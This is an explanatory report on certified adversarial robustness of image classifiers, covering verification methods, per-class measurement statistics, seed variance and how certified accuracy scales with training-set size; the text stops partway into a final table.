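# How training-set size and class coverage affect certified robustness of neural networks

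## What a robustness certificate is and what can prevent one

Certified robustness is the area of machine learning concerned with proving that small changes to an input cannot change a neural network's prediction. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which compute a score for each class (cat, truck, aeroplane and so on) and predict the class with the highest score. In 2013 and 2014, two groups of researchers showed that a network can label an image correctly but mislabel a carefully altered copy that looks the same to a person. Such a copy is called an adversarial example. Researchers then proposed many defences, but stronger attacks later broke many of them, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) recount in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. A robustness certificate is a proof, for one image and one size of change, that no alteration up to that size can change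 the prediction, including alterations that nobody has tried.

The number of images that can receive a certificate depends heavily on the network's training data. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) concluded from experiments on standard image datasets that the amount of training data is the main factor in robust performance. But several things can prevent a certificate, and training data affects some of them more than others.

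### One image and its neighbours

An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel. The network therefore receives a list of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perturbation is a second list of 3,072 numbers added to the first. A norm measures its size, and most work in the field uses one of two. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the entries, however many entries change. The ε-ball around an image x is the set of all images x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation radius.

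The two norms allow different changes to an image. With an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image may move by up to two of the 255 brightness steps. With an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, a single value may move by 36 steps if no others change, but a change spread evenly over the whole image may move each value by only about two thirds of a step. Cohen and colleagues note that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each. On CIFAR-10, each of the first two radii allows some changes that the other rules out, so a result in one norm is not comparable with a result in the other.

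A network is robust at x with radius ε if it gives every image in the ball the same prediction as x. A certificate is a proof of this. It establishes that the prediction is stable, which is not the same as correct: Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that a network which is confidently wrong about an image can hold a perfectly valid certificate for its wrong answer. For this reason the usual measures count only images that the network classifies correctly:

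- Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with no perturbation at all.
- Empirical robustness is the share that it still classifies correctly under the attacks that someone ran. It proves nothing about other attacks.
- Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a proof of robustness at radius ε exists. Some papers call it certified robust accuracy.

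The true share of robust images lies somewhere between certified accuracy and empirical robustness. For most networks nobody can compute it exactly.

Some papers use the word "certificate" for a different guarantee. In a data-poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training set to make the network learn the wrong thing, and a poisoning certificate bounds the damage, as in *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025). *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) expresses the bound in terms of how many training examples the attacker may corrupt and how much the attacker may alter their features and labels. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) notes that poisoning can influence every parameter of the network, whereas a test-time attack acts on a network that is already fixed. This report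 concerns certificates for changed inputs, which apply to a trained network and cover changes only to the image. Training data matters to them because it determines which network training produces.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Most certificates are based on the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the margin stays above zero everywhere in the ε-ball, the prediction cannot change. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, defines verification as finding the smallest margin in the ball and checking its sign. Finding it exactly is NP-complete for ordinary networks, so the known methods can take exponential time in the worst case. Practical methods therefore use a lower bound on the smallest margin. If that bound is positive, the prediction is proven not to change within the ball.

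The simplest way to get such a number is interval bound propagation. Each input value starts as an interval extending ε on either side of its original value, and the verifier propagates these intervals through the network one layer at a time. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, and both a and b lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Its interval then runs from 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2 to 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. The method takes little more computation than running the network, but it ignores how the neurons' values depend on each other. If a and b are copies of the same pixel, then 2a − b is just a, and the true range is [0.4, 0.6], a third as wide. The excess width accumulates over many layers, and the final bound on the margin can be far below zero even for an image at which the network is robust. Other methods keep track of linear relations between neurons, which gives tighter bounds but takes more computation.

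Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by dividing the problem. Most of these networks use ReLU neurons, which pass a positive number on unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. A ReLU neuron whose input interval includes zero could do either, and this uncertainty makes the bounds loose. The verifier picks one such neuron and splits the problem into a case where its input is negative and a case where it is not. The neuron is linear in each case, so the bounds tighten. If the lower bound on the margin is positive in both cases, the image is certified. If not, the verifier splits another neuron. Once it has split them all, each remaining case is a linear problem that can be solved exactly.

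A verifier that can finish this process is complete, meaning that with unlimited time it returns either a proof or a counterexample. However, the number of cases can double with every split, and real runs have a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a benchmark with a limit of 100 seconds per image. If the verifier reaches the limit without a result, it returns "unknown". The best tools in that competition have converged on combining linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.

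How well these methods work depends on how the network was trained. Li and colleagues estimate that branch and bound can handle networks of about 100,000 neurons if training favoured certification, and about 10,000 if it did not. Training that favours certification is usually certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst loss in the ball, often computed by interval bound propagation. Many recent methods make this objective less strict by adding adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples that an attack generates during training.

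### 1-Lipschitz networks

Another approach builds the proof into the network's design. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the distance between the lists of scores for any two images is at most the distance between the images. A chain of 1-Lipschitz layers is itself 1-Lipschitz, so designers make every layer 1-Lipschitz, typically with weight matrices that rotate or reflect their input without stretching it.

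The margin is the difference between two scores. If the list of scores moves by a distance d, the margin shrinks most when the higher score falls by d/√2 and the lower one rises by d/√2, so it shrinks by at most √2·d. A perturbation of ℓ2 length ε moves the scores by at most ε, so the prediction is certified at radius ε if the margin exceeds √2·ε. The certified radius is therefore the margin divided by √2.

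Suppose the network gives the cat photograph a margin of 0.30. The certified radius is 0.30/√2 ≈ 0.212. The most common test radius for such networks is 36/255 ≈ 0.141, and the image passes, as would any correctly classified image with a margin above about 0.20. At 72/255 ≈ 0.282, the next radius that papers usually report, the margin needs to be about 0.40, so the same image fails even though its prediction has not changed. Certified accuracy is therefore meaningful only at a stated radius, and it can fall steeply as the radius grows. One of the networks that Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained on CIFAR-10 for *LipNeXt* has a clean accuracy of 85.0%, and a certified accuracy of 73.2% at 36/255, 58.8% at 72/255 and 43.3% at 108/255.

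The radius that a margin guarantees depends on the network's Lipschitz limit. If the output can change a hundred times as fast as the input, a margin of 10 guarantees a radius of only 0.07. Ordinary networks have such a limit, but the easy estimate, which multiplies the limits of all the layers, is usually so high that the resulting radius is too small to be useful. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, while real networks round, and this can make a certificate false. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified certifier, and shows that an attacker who controls the weights can produce false certificates for ordinary test images.

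### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with classifiers of any size and design. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the original classifier on each copy and takes a vote. The winning class is the prediction of a new, smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies to this classifier, not to the original one.

The vote is stable because a small shift of the image barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning class, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation of ℓ2 length below

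σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the winner. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, a function that is 0 at one half, about 1.28 at 0.9 and about 2.33 at 0.99. The case of two classes shows where the formula comes from. A shift of length d can lower the winner's share from p₁ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ) at worst, and the winner keeps its majority while that value is above one half, that is, while d is below σ·Φ⁻¹(p₁). With σ = 0.25, a vote of 90% to 10% gives a radius of 0.32. A vote of 60% to 40% gives 0.06, which is too little for the 36/255 test. The lead in the vote does the work that the margin does in a 1-Lipschitz network. More noise multiplies the radius but also makes the copies harder to classify, so σ is a compromise.

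Nobody can compute p₁ and p₂ exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates them by sampling. The certificate therefore holds only with a stated high probability. Hu and colleagues, who favour the rival Lipschitz approach, consider this a fundamental weakness. They note that the accepted error rate is typically below 0.1% and that each image needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network.

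### Why a certificate fails

With any method, a test image can fail to get a certificate for one of three reasons. The network may misclassify the unperturbed image. It may classify the image correctly, but an adversarial example exists inside the ε-ball, so no sound method can certify it. Or the network may be robust at the image, but the method fails to prove it because its bounds are too loose or it runs out of time.

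Measuring clean accuracy, empirical robustness and certified accuracy on the same network lets us estimate how often each happens. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report all three for networks that they trained by a certified method and tested with a strong suite of attacks and a leading complete verifier. Subtracting each figure from the one before it gives the following percentages of the test images.

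| Images and ℓ∞ radius | Misclassified | Attack succeeded | Undecided | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.3 | 1.15 | 4.21 | 0.66 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 20.79 | 10.82 | 3.31 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46.31 | 17.00 | 0.85 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | 59.94 | 8.92 | 2.95 | 28.19 |

On CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius, about three fifths of the images without a certificate are misclassified, and fewer than one in ten are undecided. Some undecided images may have real adversarial examples that the attacks missed, so the undecided column gives an upper limit on the number of failed proofs. A better verifier could therefore raise the certified share for these networks by at most about three percentage points.

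Each network in the table learned partly from a "teacher", a network of the same design trained only adversarially. The CIFAR-10 teacher for radius 2/255 has a clean accuracy of 88.67% and withstands the attacks on 72.41% of the images, both higher than its student's figures. Yet when Melis and colleagues ran the verifier on the first ten test images, with 1,000 seconds for each, it proved none of them robust. Ten images is a small sample, and a network with a certified accuracy of 20% would also have none proved about one time in ten, but most of the teacher's 72% must still count as undecided.

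A 1-Lipschitz network needs the same three measurements. If the cat photograph had a margin of 0.15, its certified radius would be 0.106, so it would not be certified at 36/255 (about 0.141). The rule alone can't establish whether an adversarial example exists between those two distances. A successful attack would prove that one does, but if every attack fails, the image remains undecided. In randomized smoothing, an image can also remain undecided because the sample of noisy copies is too small to put a firm lower limit on p₁.

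### Which failures training data can change

Misclassification is the plainest case. It is an ordinary failure to learn, and more or better examples of the class are an ordinary remedy.

If an image has a real adversarial example, the network's decision boundary, the surface where its prediction switches from one class to another, passes within ε of that image. Robust training pushes the boundary away from the training images, but it is hard to get the same effect on new images. Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 passes through the data, with a loss that rewards wide margins. One network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on its training images at an ℓ2 radius of 1, seven times the usual test radius, but did far worse on test images. It had enough capacity for wide margins around its training images but lacked them around new images, and more training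 examples could plausibly provide them. Prach and Lampert note that the experiment does not show that the same network would be large enough for a much bigger training set.

The training objective can strongly affect how many images loose bounds and timeouts leave undecided. The teacher and student on CIFAR-10 have the same design and learned from the same training images, but because their training objectives differed, the undecided share is about 3% for one and probably most of 72% for the other. The direct remedies are certified training, a tighter verifier, a longer time limit or a 1-Lipschitz design. Data can help only indirectly, by widening the true margin until even a loose bound is above zero. For example, if a verifier underestimates the smallest margin in the ball by 0.1, an image where that margin is 0.05 stays undecided, but it would be certified if the margin widened to 0.2.

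### Class coverage: count and variety

Class coverage is how many labelled training images a class has and how much of the class's natural variation they span, including poses, backgrounds, lighting and kinds of object. "More data" for a class can therefore mean more images or more variety. For example, a stop-sign class with 1,000 video frames from one drive past one sign has more images but less variety than a class with 200 photographs of 200 different signs.

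A theorem of Prach and Lampert shows why variety in the training set matters to a certificate. They consider data for which some classifier is robust at an ℓ∞ radius δ, so images of different classes lie at least 2δ apart. They use the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new image the label of the closest training image. If a training image lies within δ of a test image, no perturbation of size up to δ/2 can change the label, because the perturbed image is still at most 1.5δ from that training image and at least 1.5δ from any image in another class. The guarantee depends on having a training image close to the test image, so adding near-copies of images that are far from it does not help.

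The theorem also shows that 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ independent examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy on average, where d is the number of input values and the brackets mean rounding up. With δ = 0.1, this is 3,700 examples for two input values and 370 billion for ten. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, it is 37 × 10³⁰⁷², far too many to be practical. Neural networks clearly need fewer, so the theorem explains a mechanism but can't be used to decide how many images to collect.

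In practice, the two parts of coverage, the number of images and their variety, tend to increase or decrease together. Independently drawn images add to both, while near-duplicates add only to the count. Deleting half of the cat images at random halves the count but may leave most of the variety. Deleting every image of a cat from behind may barely reduce the count, but test images of cats from behind can then lose their margin, and therefore their certificates, even where the network still labels them correctly.

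## Measuring certified robustness class by class

A loss of certified accuracy in one class barely changes the overall figure. If a test set has ten classes of equal size and certified accuracy for cats falls from 60% to 30%, that drop lowers overall certified accuracy by only three percentage points. Checking whether a class lacks training data therefore starts with its per-class certified accuracy, computed on that class's test images alone.

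### The procedure at a fixed radius

The measurement has five steps:

1. Fix the norm and ε before looking at any results, because the order of two networks can reverse from one radius to another.
2. Draw the same number of test images at random from each class, using only images that played no part in training or in choosing the network.
3. Run the same verifier on every image, with the same time limit.
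4. Record each image as misclassified, falsified (the verifier or an attack found an adversarial example in the ε-ball), verified or unknown.
5. Report all four counts for each class, with an interval around the verified share.

Per-class certified accuracy is the percentage of all images in a class, including misclassified ones, that the network classifies correctly and a verifier certifies. In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, Bosman, Münz and colleagues tested a network that recognises 99.7% of handwritten ones but only 82.9% of eights. If a verifier certified 70 of every 83 eights that this network gets right, it would certify 84% of the correctly classified eights, but the certified accuracy for eights would be only 70%.

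For a 1-Lipschitz network, the margin replaces the verifier in step 3, so only an attack can separate falsified images from unknown ones.

### Unknown results

Most unknowns are timeouts, and there can be enough of them to reverse a comparison. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a benchmark based on six image classifiers that Kaulen produced by certified training. He ran α,β-CROWN, which has won the competition every year since 2021, on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 (5%) timed out, and the rate per network ranged from 1.3% to 14.3%.

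Two of the networks classify CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and differ in width. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

| Network | Verified (%) | Timed out (%) | Misclassified or falsified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04 | 6.58 | 27.38 |
| Wide | 60.28 | 14.33 | 25.39 |

If timeouts counted as failures, the wide network would look about six points less robust than the other, with a certified accuracy of 60.28% against 66.04%. But it has fewer proven failures, and if all the timed-out images were in fact robust, it would lead by 74.6% to 72.6%. These results therefore don't show which network is robust on more images. Both certified accuracies are still correct, but a low value can simply mean that the verifier needs more time.

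The number of unknowns also depends on the tool. For the competition, Kaulen selected 60 of these tasks, ranging from easy ones to ones that had timed out, and allowed an average of six minutes for each. α,β-CROWN proved 27 robust and found adversarial examples for 11. PyRAT, which came third overall, proved only 6 robust and found adversarial examples for 10. Both tools were given the same networks and images, so the difference in proofs comes from the tools, not the networks. The competition's scoring reflects this by giving zero points for an unknown, while a correct proof or counterexample earns ten and a wrong answer loses 150.

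When a verifier returns "unknown" for some inputs in a class, the number of robust inputs is known only as a range. If it certifies 60 of 100 cat images and returns "unknown" for 15, and the other 25 are misclassified or falsified, the network is robust on between 60 and 75 of the images. If one class has many more unknowns than the rest, a longer time limit or a second verifier is an easier first step than collecting images.

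### How many images each class needs

Verification is slow, and the 2,994 timeouts alone took about 35 days of running time. Testing only a few images per class would be faster, but it would provide very little evidence about each class's robustness.

Suppose a verifier certifies five out of five cat images. If the true share of certifiable cat images is p, the chance of this result is p⁵. A two-sided 95% interval excludes values of p so low that this chance is below 2.5%. Setting p⁵ = 0.025 gives p = 0.478, so the interval runs from about 48% to 100%. A class in which half the images cannot be certified would still produce five successes out of five about 3% of the time. With 20 out of 20, the lower end is 0.025^(1/20), or 83%, and with 100 out of 100 it is 96%.

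When only some of the images pass, both ends of the interval have to be calculated. The table gives exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% intervals, which follow from the same reasoning.

| Images tested in the class | If all are certified | If 60% are certified |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% to 100% | 15% to 95% |
| 20 | 83% to 100% | 36% to 81% |
| 100 | 96% to 100% | 50% to 70% |

With five images per class, scores of 100% and 60% are statistically indistinguishable. By the same calculation, the certified accuracy of the previous section's adversarially trained "teacher" could be anything up to 31%, although Melis and colleagues' verifier proved none of ten images robust for it.

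Comparing two classes takes more images than measuring one, because both figures are uncertain. With 100 images per class and about half of each class certified, a gap of less than about 14 points could be due to chance. With 1,000 images per class, the number in the full CIFAR-10 test set, that threshold is about 4 points.

When ten classes each have a separate 95% interval, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value can be as high as 40%, and the error is likely to be in the class that looks weakest. A simple correction is to use 99.5% intervals. Five successes out of five then give a lower bound of only 30%.

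Unknowns widen the range further. With 60 cats verified and 15 unknown out of 100, a cautious interval for the truly robust share runs from the lower confidence limit for 60 out of 100 to the upper confidence limit for 75 out of 100, which gives 50% to 83%.

### The critical ε of each image

A fixed ε gives one yes-or-no result per image. The alternative is to find each image's critical ε, the largest radius at which the network provably still classifies it correctly. A network that is robust at one radius is also robust at every smaller one, so a binary search can find this value. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues searched 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, in practice running two queries in parallel. The verifier tries a radius near the middle of the range, and the search continues among larger radii after a proof or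 smaller radii after a counterexample. If the verifier finds a proof at 0.003 and a counterexample at 0.005, the search records 0.003. On small MNIST networks, each image took about 12 queries and three and a half hours of processor time on average.

The search gives certified accuracy at every radius, which is the share of images whose critical ε is at least that large, with the critical ε of misclassified images set to zero. Results at a single radius can mislead because the ranking of two networks can change with the radius. Among the training images that each of two networks classified correctly, the first network was robust on 100% at ε = 0.012 and the second on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%.

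Bosman and colleagues found that the critical ε values of 11 out of 12 MNIST networks with ordinary training were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. If this pattern held, a tester could estimate the whole distribution from a modest sample. However, each test used at most about 100 images, so it could miss moderate departures from the pattern, and most of the adversarially trained networks did not fit it. The networks also differed in which images were easy to perturb. The rank correlation between two networks' critical ε values on the same test images averaged only 0.39.

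In their per-class study, Bosman and colleagues applied the method to 100 test images of each digit on three MNIST networks. They compared digits with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves. Most pairs of digits had significantly different robustness distributions, although on one network the differences among twos, fives and sixes were not significant. That network's accuracy ranges only from 96.8% to 99.0% across digits, so nearly equal accuracy does not imply equal robustness.

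They also found that one network can be more robust than another on one digit and less robust on a different digit. A class that is weak on one network may not be weak on another, so reports of per-class results should specify the network as well as the class.

A variant of the search looks for the radius at which an image can be changed into one particular other class. For 100 images of the digit nine, the distribution of these radii depended strongly on the target digit. When a class is weak, this variant can identify which neighbouring class is responsible. It is also useful when some mistakes are more serious than others.

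The method works less well on harder images. When queries time out, the search finds only a range, from the largest radius with a proof to the smallest with a counterexample. For one network trained on German traffic signs, Bosman and colleagues had unresolved queries inside that range for 25% of test images after ordinary training and about 66% after adversarial training. For a small CIFAR-10 network, no query succeeded on 30% of the images after ordinary training and 62% after one form of adversarial training. Because a change in training can affect the number of images with unresolved queries as well as the robustness, a report should give both ends of the range.

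### GF-Score

Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, propose a much cheaper way to compare classes, which requires no verifier and no attacks. They first convert the network's class scores into values between 0 and 1. Each image then receives

g = √(π/2) · max(value of the correct class − highest other value, 0).

If the correct class has 0.9 and the runner-up 0.5, then g is 1.25 × 0.4, or about 0.50. For a misclassified image, g is zero. A class's score is the average of g over its images, and the network's overall score is the average of the class scores, weighted by class size. The overall score already existed as GREAT Score, which uses images sampled from a generative model. Shah and colleagues added the class scores.

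They scored 17 CIFAR-10 networks from a public leaderboard of robust models. Cats had the lowest score on 13 networks and dogs on the other 4, while cars had the highest on 10. On the network with the best overall score, 0.526, cats scored 0.335 and cars 0.654. They attribute the pattern to properties of the images, such as the resemblance between cats and dogs.

The guarantee has a statistical part and a geometric part, and the statistical part is sound. With 1,000 independent samples in each of ten classes, all ten scores lie within 0.069 of their true averages with 95% probability. The gap between the best and worst class can therefore be off by up to twice that, about 0.137. The measured gap is smaller than this on three of the 17 networks. With 50 images in each of 1,000 classes, as in the paper's ImageNet test set, the same formula gives an error of up to 0.41, which is too large to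 identify a weakest class with confidence.

Shah and colleagues treat g as a proven lower limit on the ℓ2 distance to the nearest adversarial example, but this is doubtful. Before the conversion, their method divides the network's scores by an adjustable number, the temperature. This changes no prediction, so every adversarial example stays where it is. Yet raising the temperature from 1 to 2.7 lowers one network's overall score from 0.526 to 0.330 and raises another's from 0.222 to 0.324. In the version used for ImageNet, a temperature close to zero pushes g towards 1.25 for every correctly classified image, no matter how close its nearest adversarial example is. The top class's lead in the scores gives a distance only if something limits how fast the scores can change, as the design of a 1-Lipschitz network does.

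Even where the limit holds, a class's average score does not determine its certified accuracy. If every image in one class scores 0.3, and half the images in another score 0.6 and the rest score 0, the two classes have the same GF-Score. But at a radius of 0.5, no images in the first class would pass, while half of those in the second would. GF-Score is useful for choosing which classes to verify first, but it does not replace verification.

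### How much the training seed matters

All these methods measure one trained network, but training involves chance. A number called the seed determines the network's random starting weights and usually the order of the training examples. To measure the seed's effect, Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST, differing only in their seeds, until each reached 99.4% test accuracy. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with an ℓ∞ radius and a limit of five minutes per query. They repeated the experiment with networks trained to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars, stopping training at 84% accuracy.

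The ten MNIST networks were almost equally accurate, with a mean of 99.468% and a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Their certified robustness varied much more. At ε = 0.007 the verifier certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. Le and Cao also split the 100 images into halves and correlated the networks' results on one half with their results on the other. The table includes these correlations.

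| Images | ε | Mean certified (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 | 0.42 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 | 0.46 |
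| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 | 0.58 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 0.73 |

Part of the MNIST spread comes from the steepness of the curve. Between ε = 0.006 and 0.008, the mean falls by 59 points, or about 30 points per 0.001. If the typical critical ε of two seeds differs by just 0.001, their certified shares at 0.007 can therefore differ by about 30 points. Timeouts may also contribute, because Le and Cao count only verified images, so a network on which the verifier is slow scores low even if it is robust.

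The split halves help to separate real differences between networks from the luck of the test images. On MNIST, a network that did well on one half almost always did well on the other, so the seeds did produce networks of different robustness. On Mars frost the correlation between halves was much weaker, and Le and Cao conclude that a lucky seed may lose its advantage on new images. But small samples can also produce weak correlations. If ten networks had the same true certified share, their measured shares on 100 images could still have a standard deviation of up to five points, close to what Le and Cao measured at most radii, and halves of 50 images are noisier still. With only ten networks, a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with any true value from about −0.4 to 0.8.

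Le and Cao then compared these spreads with the largest gain reported in each of 11 papers on certified robustness from 2019 to 2026. The gains ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 percentage points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. The largest MNIST standard deviation is significantly greater than all of these gains. The largest Mars frost standard deviation, 11.8 points, is significantly greater than all but the largest gain.

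The published gains may still be real. Le and Cao used ordinary training, while the 11 papers propose methods designed for certified robustness, which may vary less between seeds. But without repeated training runs, readers of those papers can't tell whether the gains were luck.

### What a comparison of training sets requires

Suppose someone adds 500 cat images to a training set, retrains the network and sees the certified accuracy for cats rise. The rise could be due to chance in the choice of test images or random seed.

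Testing both networks on the same images reduces the noise from the choice of test images. Only the images whose result changed then help compare them. If 12 cats gained a certificate and 4 lost one, the net gain is 8, but 16 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about 8% of the time. Even a clear result would show only that one network is better than the other, not that the extra training images made it better, because a new seed alone could have produced the same difference.

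Only repeated training can reduce the second kind of chance. If s is the standard deviation between seeds and n is the number of networks trained on each version of the data, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of s·√(2/n). With one network per version and s = 28.9, the standard error is 41 points, so even a rise of 40 points could easily be due to chance. With s = 6, it is 8.5 points, and a rise of 10 points would still be weak evidence of a real effect. Adding test images does not reduce this error, because it leaves s unchanged.

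An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of d points at the usual 5% significance level requires n to be about 15.7 × (s/d)², where n is the number of networks trained on each version of the training set. The following are the values of n for three of the spreads that Le and Cao measured.

| Standard deviation between seeds (points) | To detect a 10-point gain | To detect a 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|
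| 6.0 | 6 | 23 |
| 11.8 | 22 | 88 |
| 28.9 | 132 | 525 |

It makes sense to train a few networks on the unchanged data and measure s for the class in question before deciding whether the comparison is feasible. The overall value of s is a poor guide to the value for a single class, because ups and downs in different classes partly cancel in the average. With classes of equal size, the typical class varies at least as much as the average does.

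Comparisons before and after adding training data must use the same norm, time limit, verifier and hardware, and should report the share of inputs the verifier could not decide for both versions of the network. If the verified share rises by as much as this undecided share falls, the new data may only have made the network easier to verify. Testing at two or three radii helps show whether a difference looks large only because certified accuracy drops steeply near one of them.

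The choice of class can also bias the result. The weakest of ten classes probably scored low partly by chance, so its score will tend to rise on the next run even without new data. To avoid this bias, researchers can choose the class using one set of networks and test images, then use fresh seeds and different images to measure its robustness both before and after adding the new data.

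## How certified accuracy grows with the size of the training set

The simplest way to measure the effect of training-set size is to train the same network on increasingly large subsets of one dataset. Prach and Lampert did this with MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has small colour images like CIFAR-10's but in 100 classes. Prach's doctoral thesis, *Robust Image Classification with 1-Lipschitz Networks* (2025), presents the same experiments in some more detail.

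### Training on subsets

The full CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images (5,000 per class), and the smallest subset had 48 images. Prach and Lampert trained two 1-Lipschitz networks on each subset: a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, and a multilayer perceptron, in which every layer connects all its inputs to all its outputs. They also estimated the results of randomized smoothing and trained an ordinary network for comparison. The test radius was 36/255 in the ℓ2 norm.

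They trained every network with the same amount of computation. One pass through 12,500 images takes a quarter as many training steps as one pass through 50,000, so when they cut the dataset to a quarter of its size, they made four times as many passes. Otherwise, the networks with less data would also have trained for less time, and the results would not have separated the effect of less data from the effect of less training.

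Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy, and the convolutional 1-Lipschitz network reached 62% on the full set of 50,000 images. The lowest possible starting point is about 10%, because a network that labels every image "cat" is right on a tenth of them and no perturbation can change its output. Going from 48 images to 50,000 takes about ten doublings, so 5 points per doubling would account for about 50 of the 52 points between 10% and 62%.

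The other two datasets, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, show the lower and upper ends of the curve. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 stays almost flat at first, which is unsurprising because a subset of 48 images leaves at least 52 of the 100 classes without an example. It then rises, but only to about 30% with all 50,000 images. MNIST is much easier. The published chart's scale starts at 70%, which suggests that 58 handwritten digits were enough to reach roughly that level, and the curve flattens as it approaches 100%. Prach and Lampert conclude that certified accuracy follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of the training-set size, and that CIFAR-10 is currently on the steep part.

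After long training, the convolutional network and the multilayer perceptron had very similar certified accuracy on all three datasets. In ordinary image classification, convolutional networks have a clear advantage because they are built on the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in an image. That assumption seems to do little to reduce the number of training images needed for certified robustness.

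Le and Cao's measurements in the previous section suggest that variation between random seeds can hide the 5-point gain from a single doubling. The overall trend is much harder to attribute to luck, because it extends over ten doublings and appears with different datasets and network designs. The slope on a new dataset is therefore easier to measure by comparing networks trained on a quarter of the images with networks trained on all of them. If the gain is again about 5 points per doubling, the two groups will differ by about 10 points, and detecting that difference takes about a quarter as many training runs as detecting a 5-point difference.

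The rate of 5 points per doubling applies to doubling every class at once with new images collected in the same way as the old ones, not with near-copies. Doubling only one class may have a different effect.

### Longer training on the same images

Extra computation alone raised certified accuracy much less than extra data did. Prach and Lampert trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and varied the number of passes from 24 to 30,000. Certified accuracy improved, but the curves flattened as training grew longer. The chart's scale runs from about 45% to 60%, so the total gain was probably around 15 points for 1,250 times as much training, or just over ten doublings. Ten doublings of the data, with computation held constant, produced a gain about three times as large.

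Prach infers that data is currently the main bottleneck, but expects the best results from increasing data and computation together, because longer training helps more when there is more data to learn from.

This conclusion applies to a given training method. Hu and colleagues trained a network without generated images that has a certified accuracy of 73.2% at the same radius. That is 11 points more than the 62% Prach and Lampert achieved with the same 50,000 photographs, or as much as two doublings of the data would add. The improvement came from a different design, a different training procedure and a large network of 256 million parameters.

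*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025), which also concerns 1-Lipschitz networks, makes the same claim as Prach and Lampert that robust training needs far more data, and adds that it needs larger networks too. It puts both increases at an order of magnitude. However, a six-point gain it reports came from making a network 16 times larger, not from adding images, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of more data.

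### How many images would 90% require?

If certified accuracy keeps rising by 5 points with each doubling of the training set, the 28-point rise from 62% to 90% would take 5.6 doublings. That would require about 49 times as many images, increasing the training set from 50,000 to about 2.4 million.

This estimate is optimistic because the curve is S-shaped. Certified accuracy cannot pass 100%, so the gain per doubling must shrink somewhere on the way. To see how much this matters, suppose that the gain per doubling is proportional to the distance from the floor of 10% multiplied by the distance from some ceiling. This gives a logistic curve, a standard S-shape. If the slope at 62% is 5 points per doubling, the requirement becomes:

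| Assumed curve | Doublings from 50,000 | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
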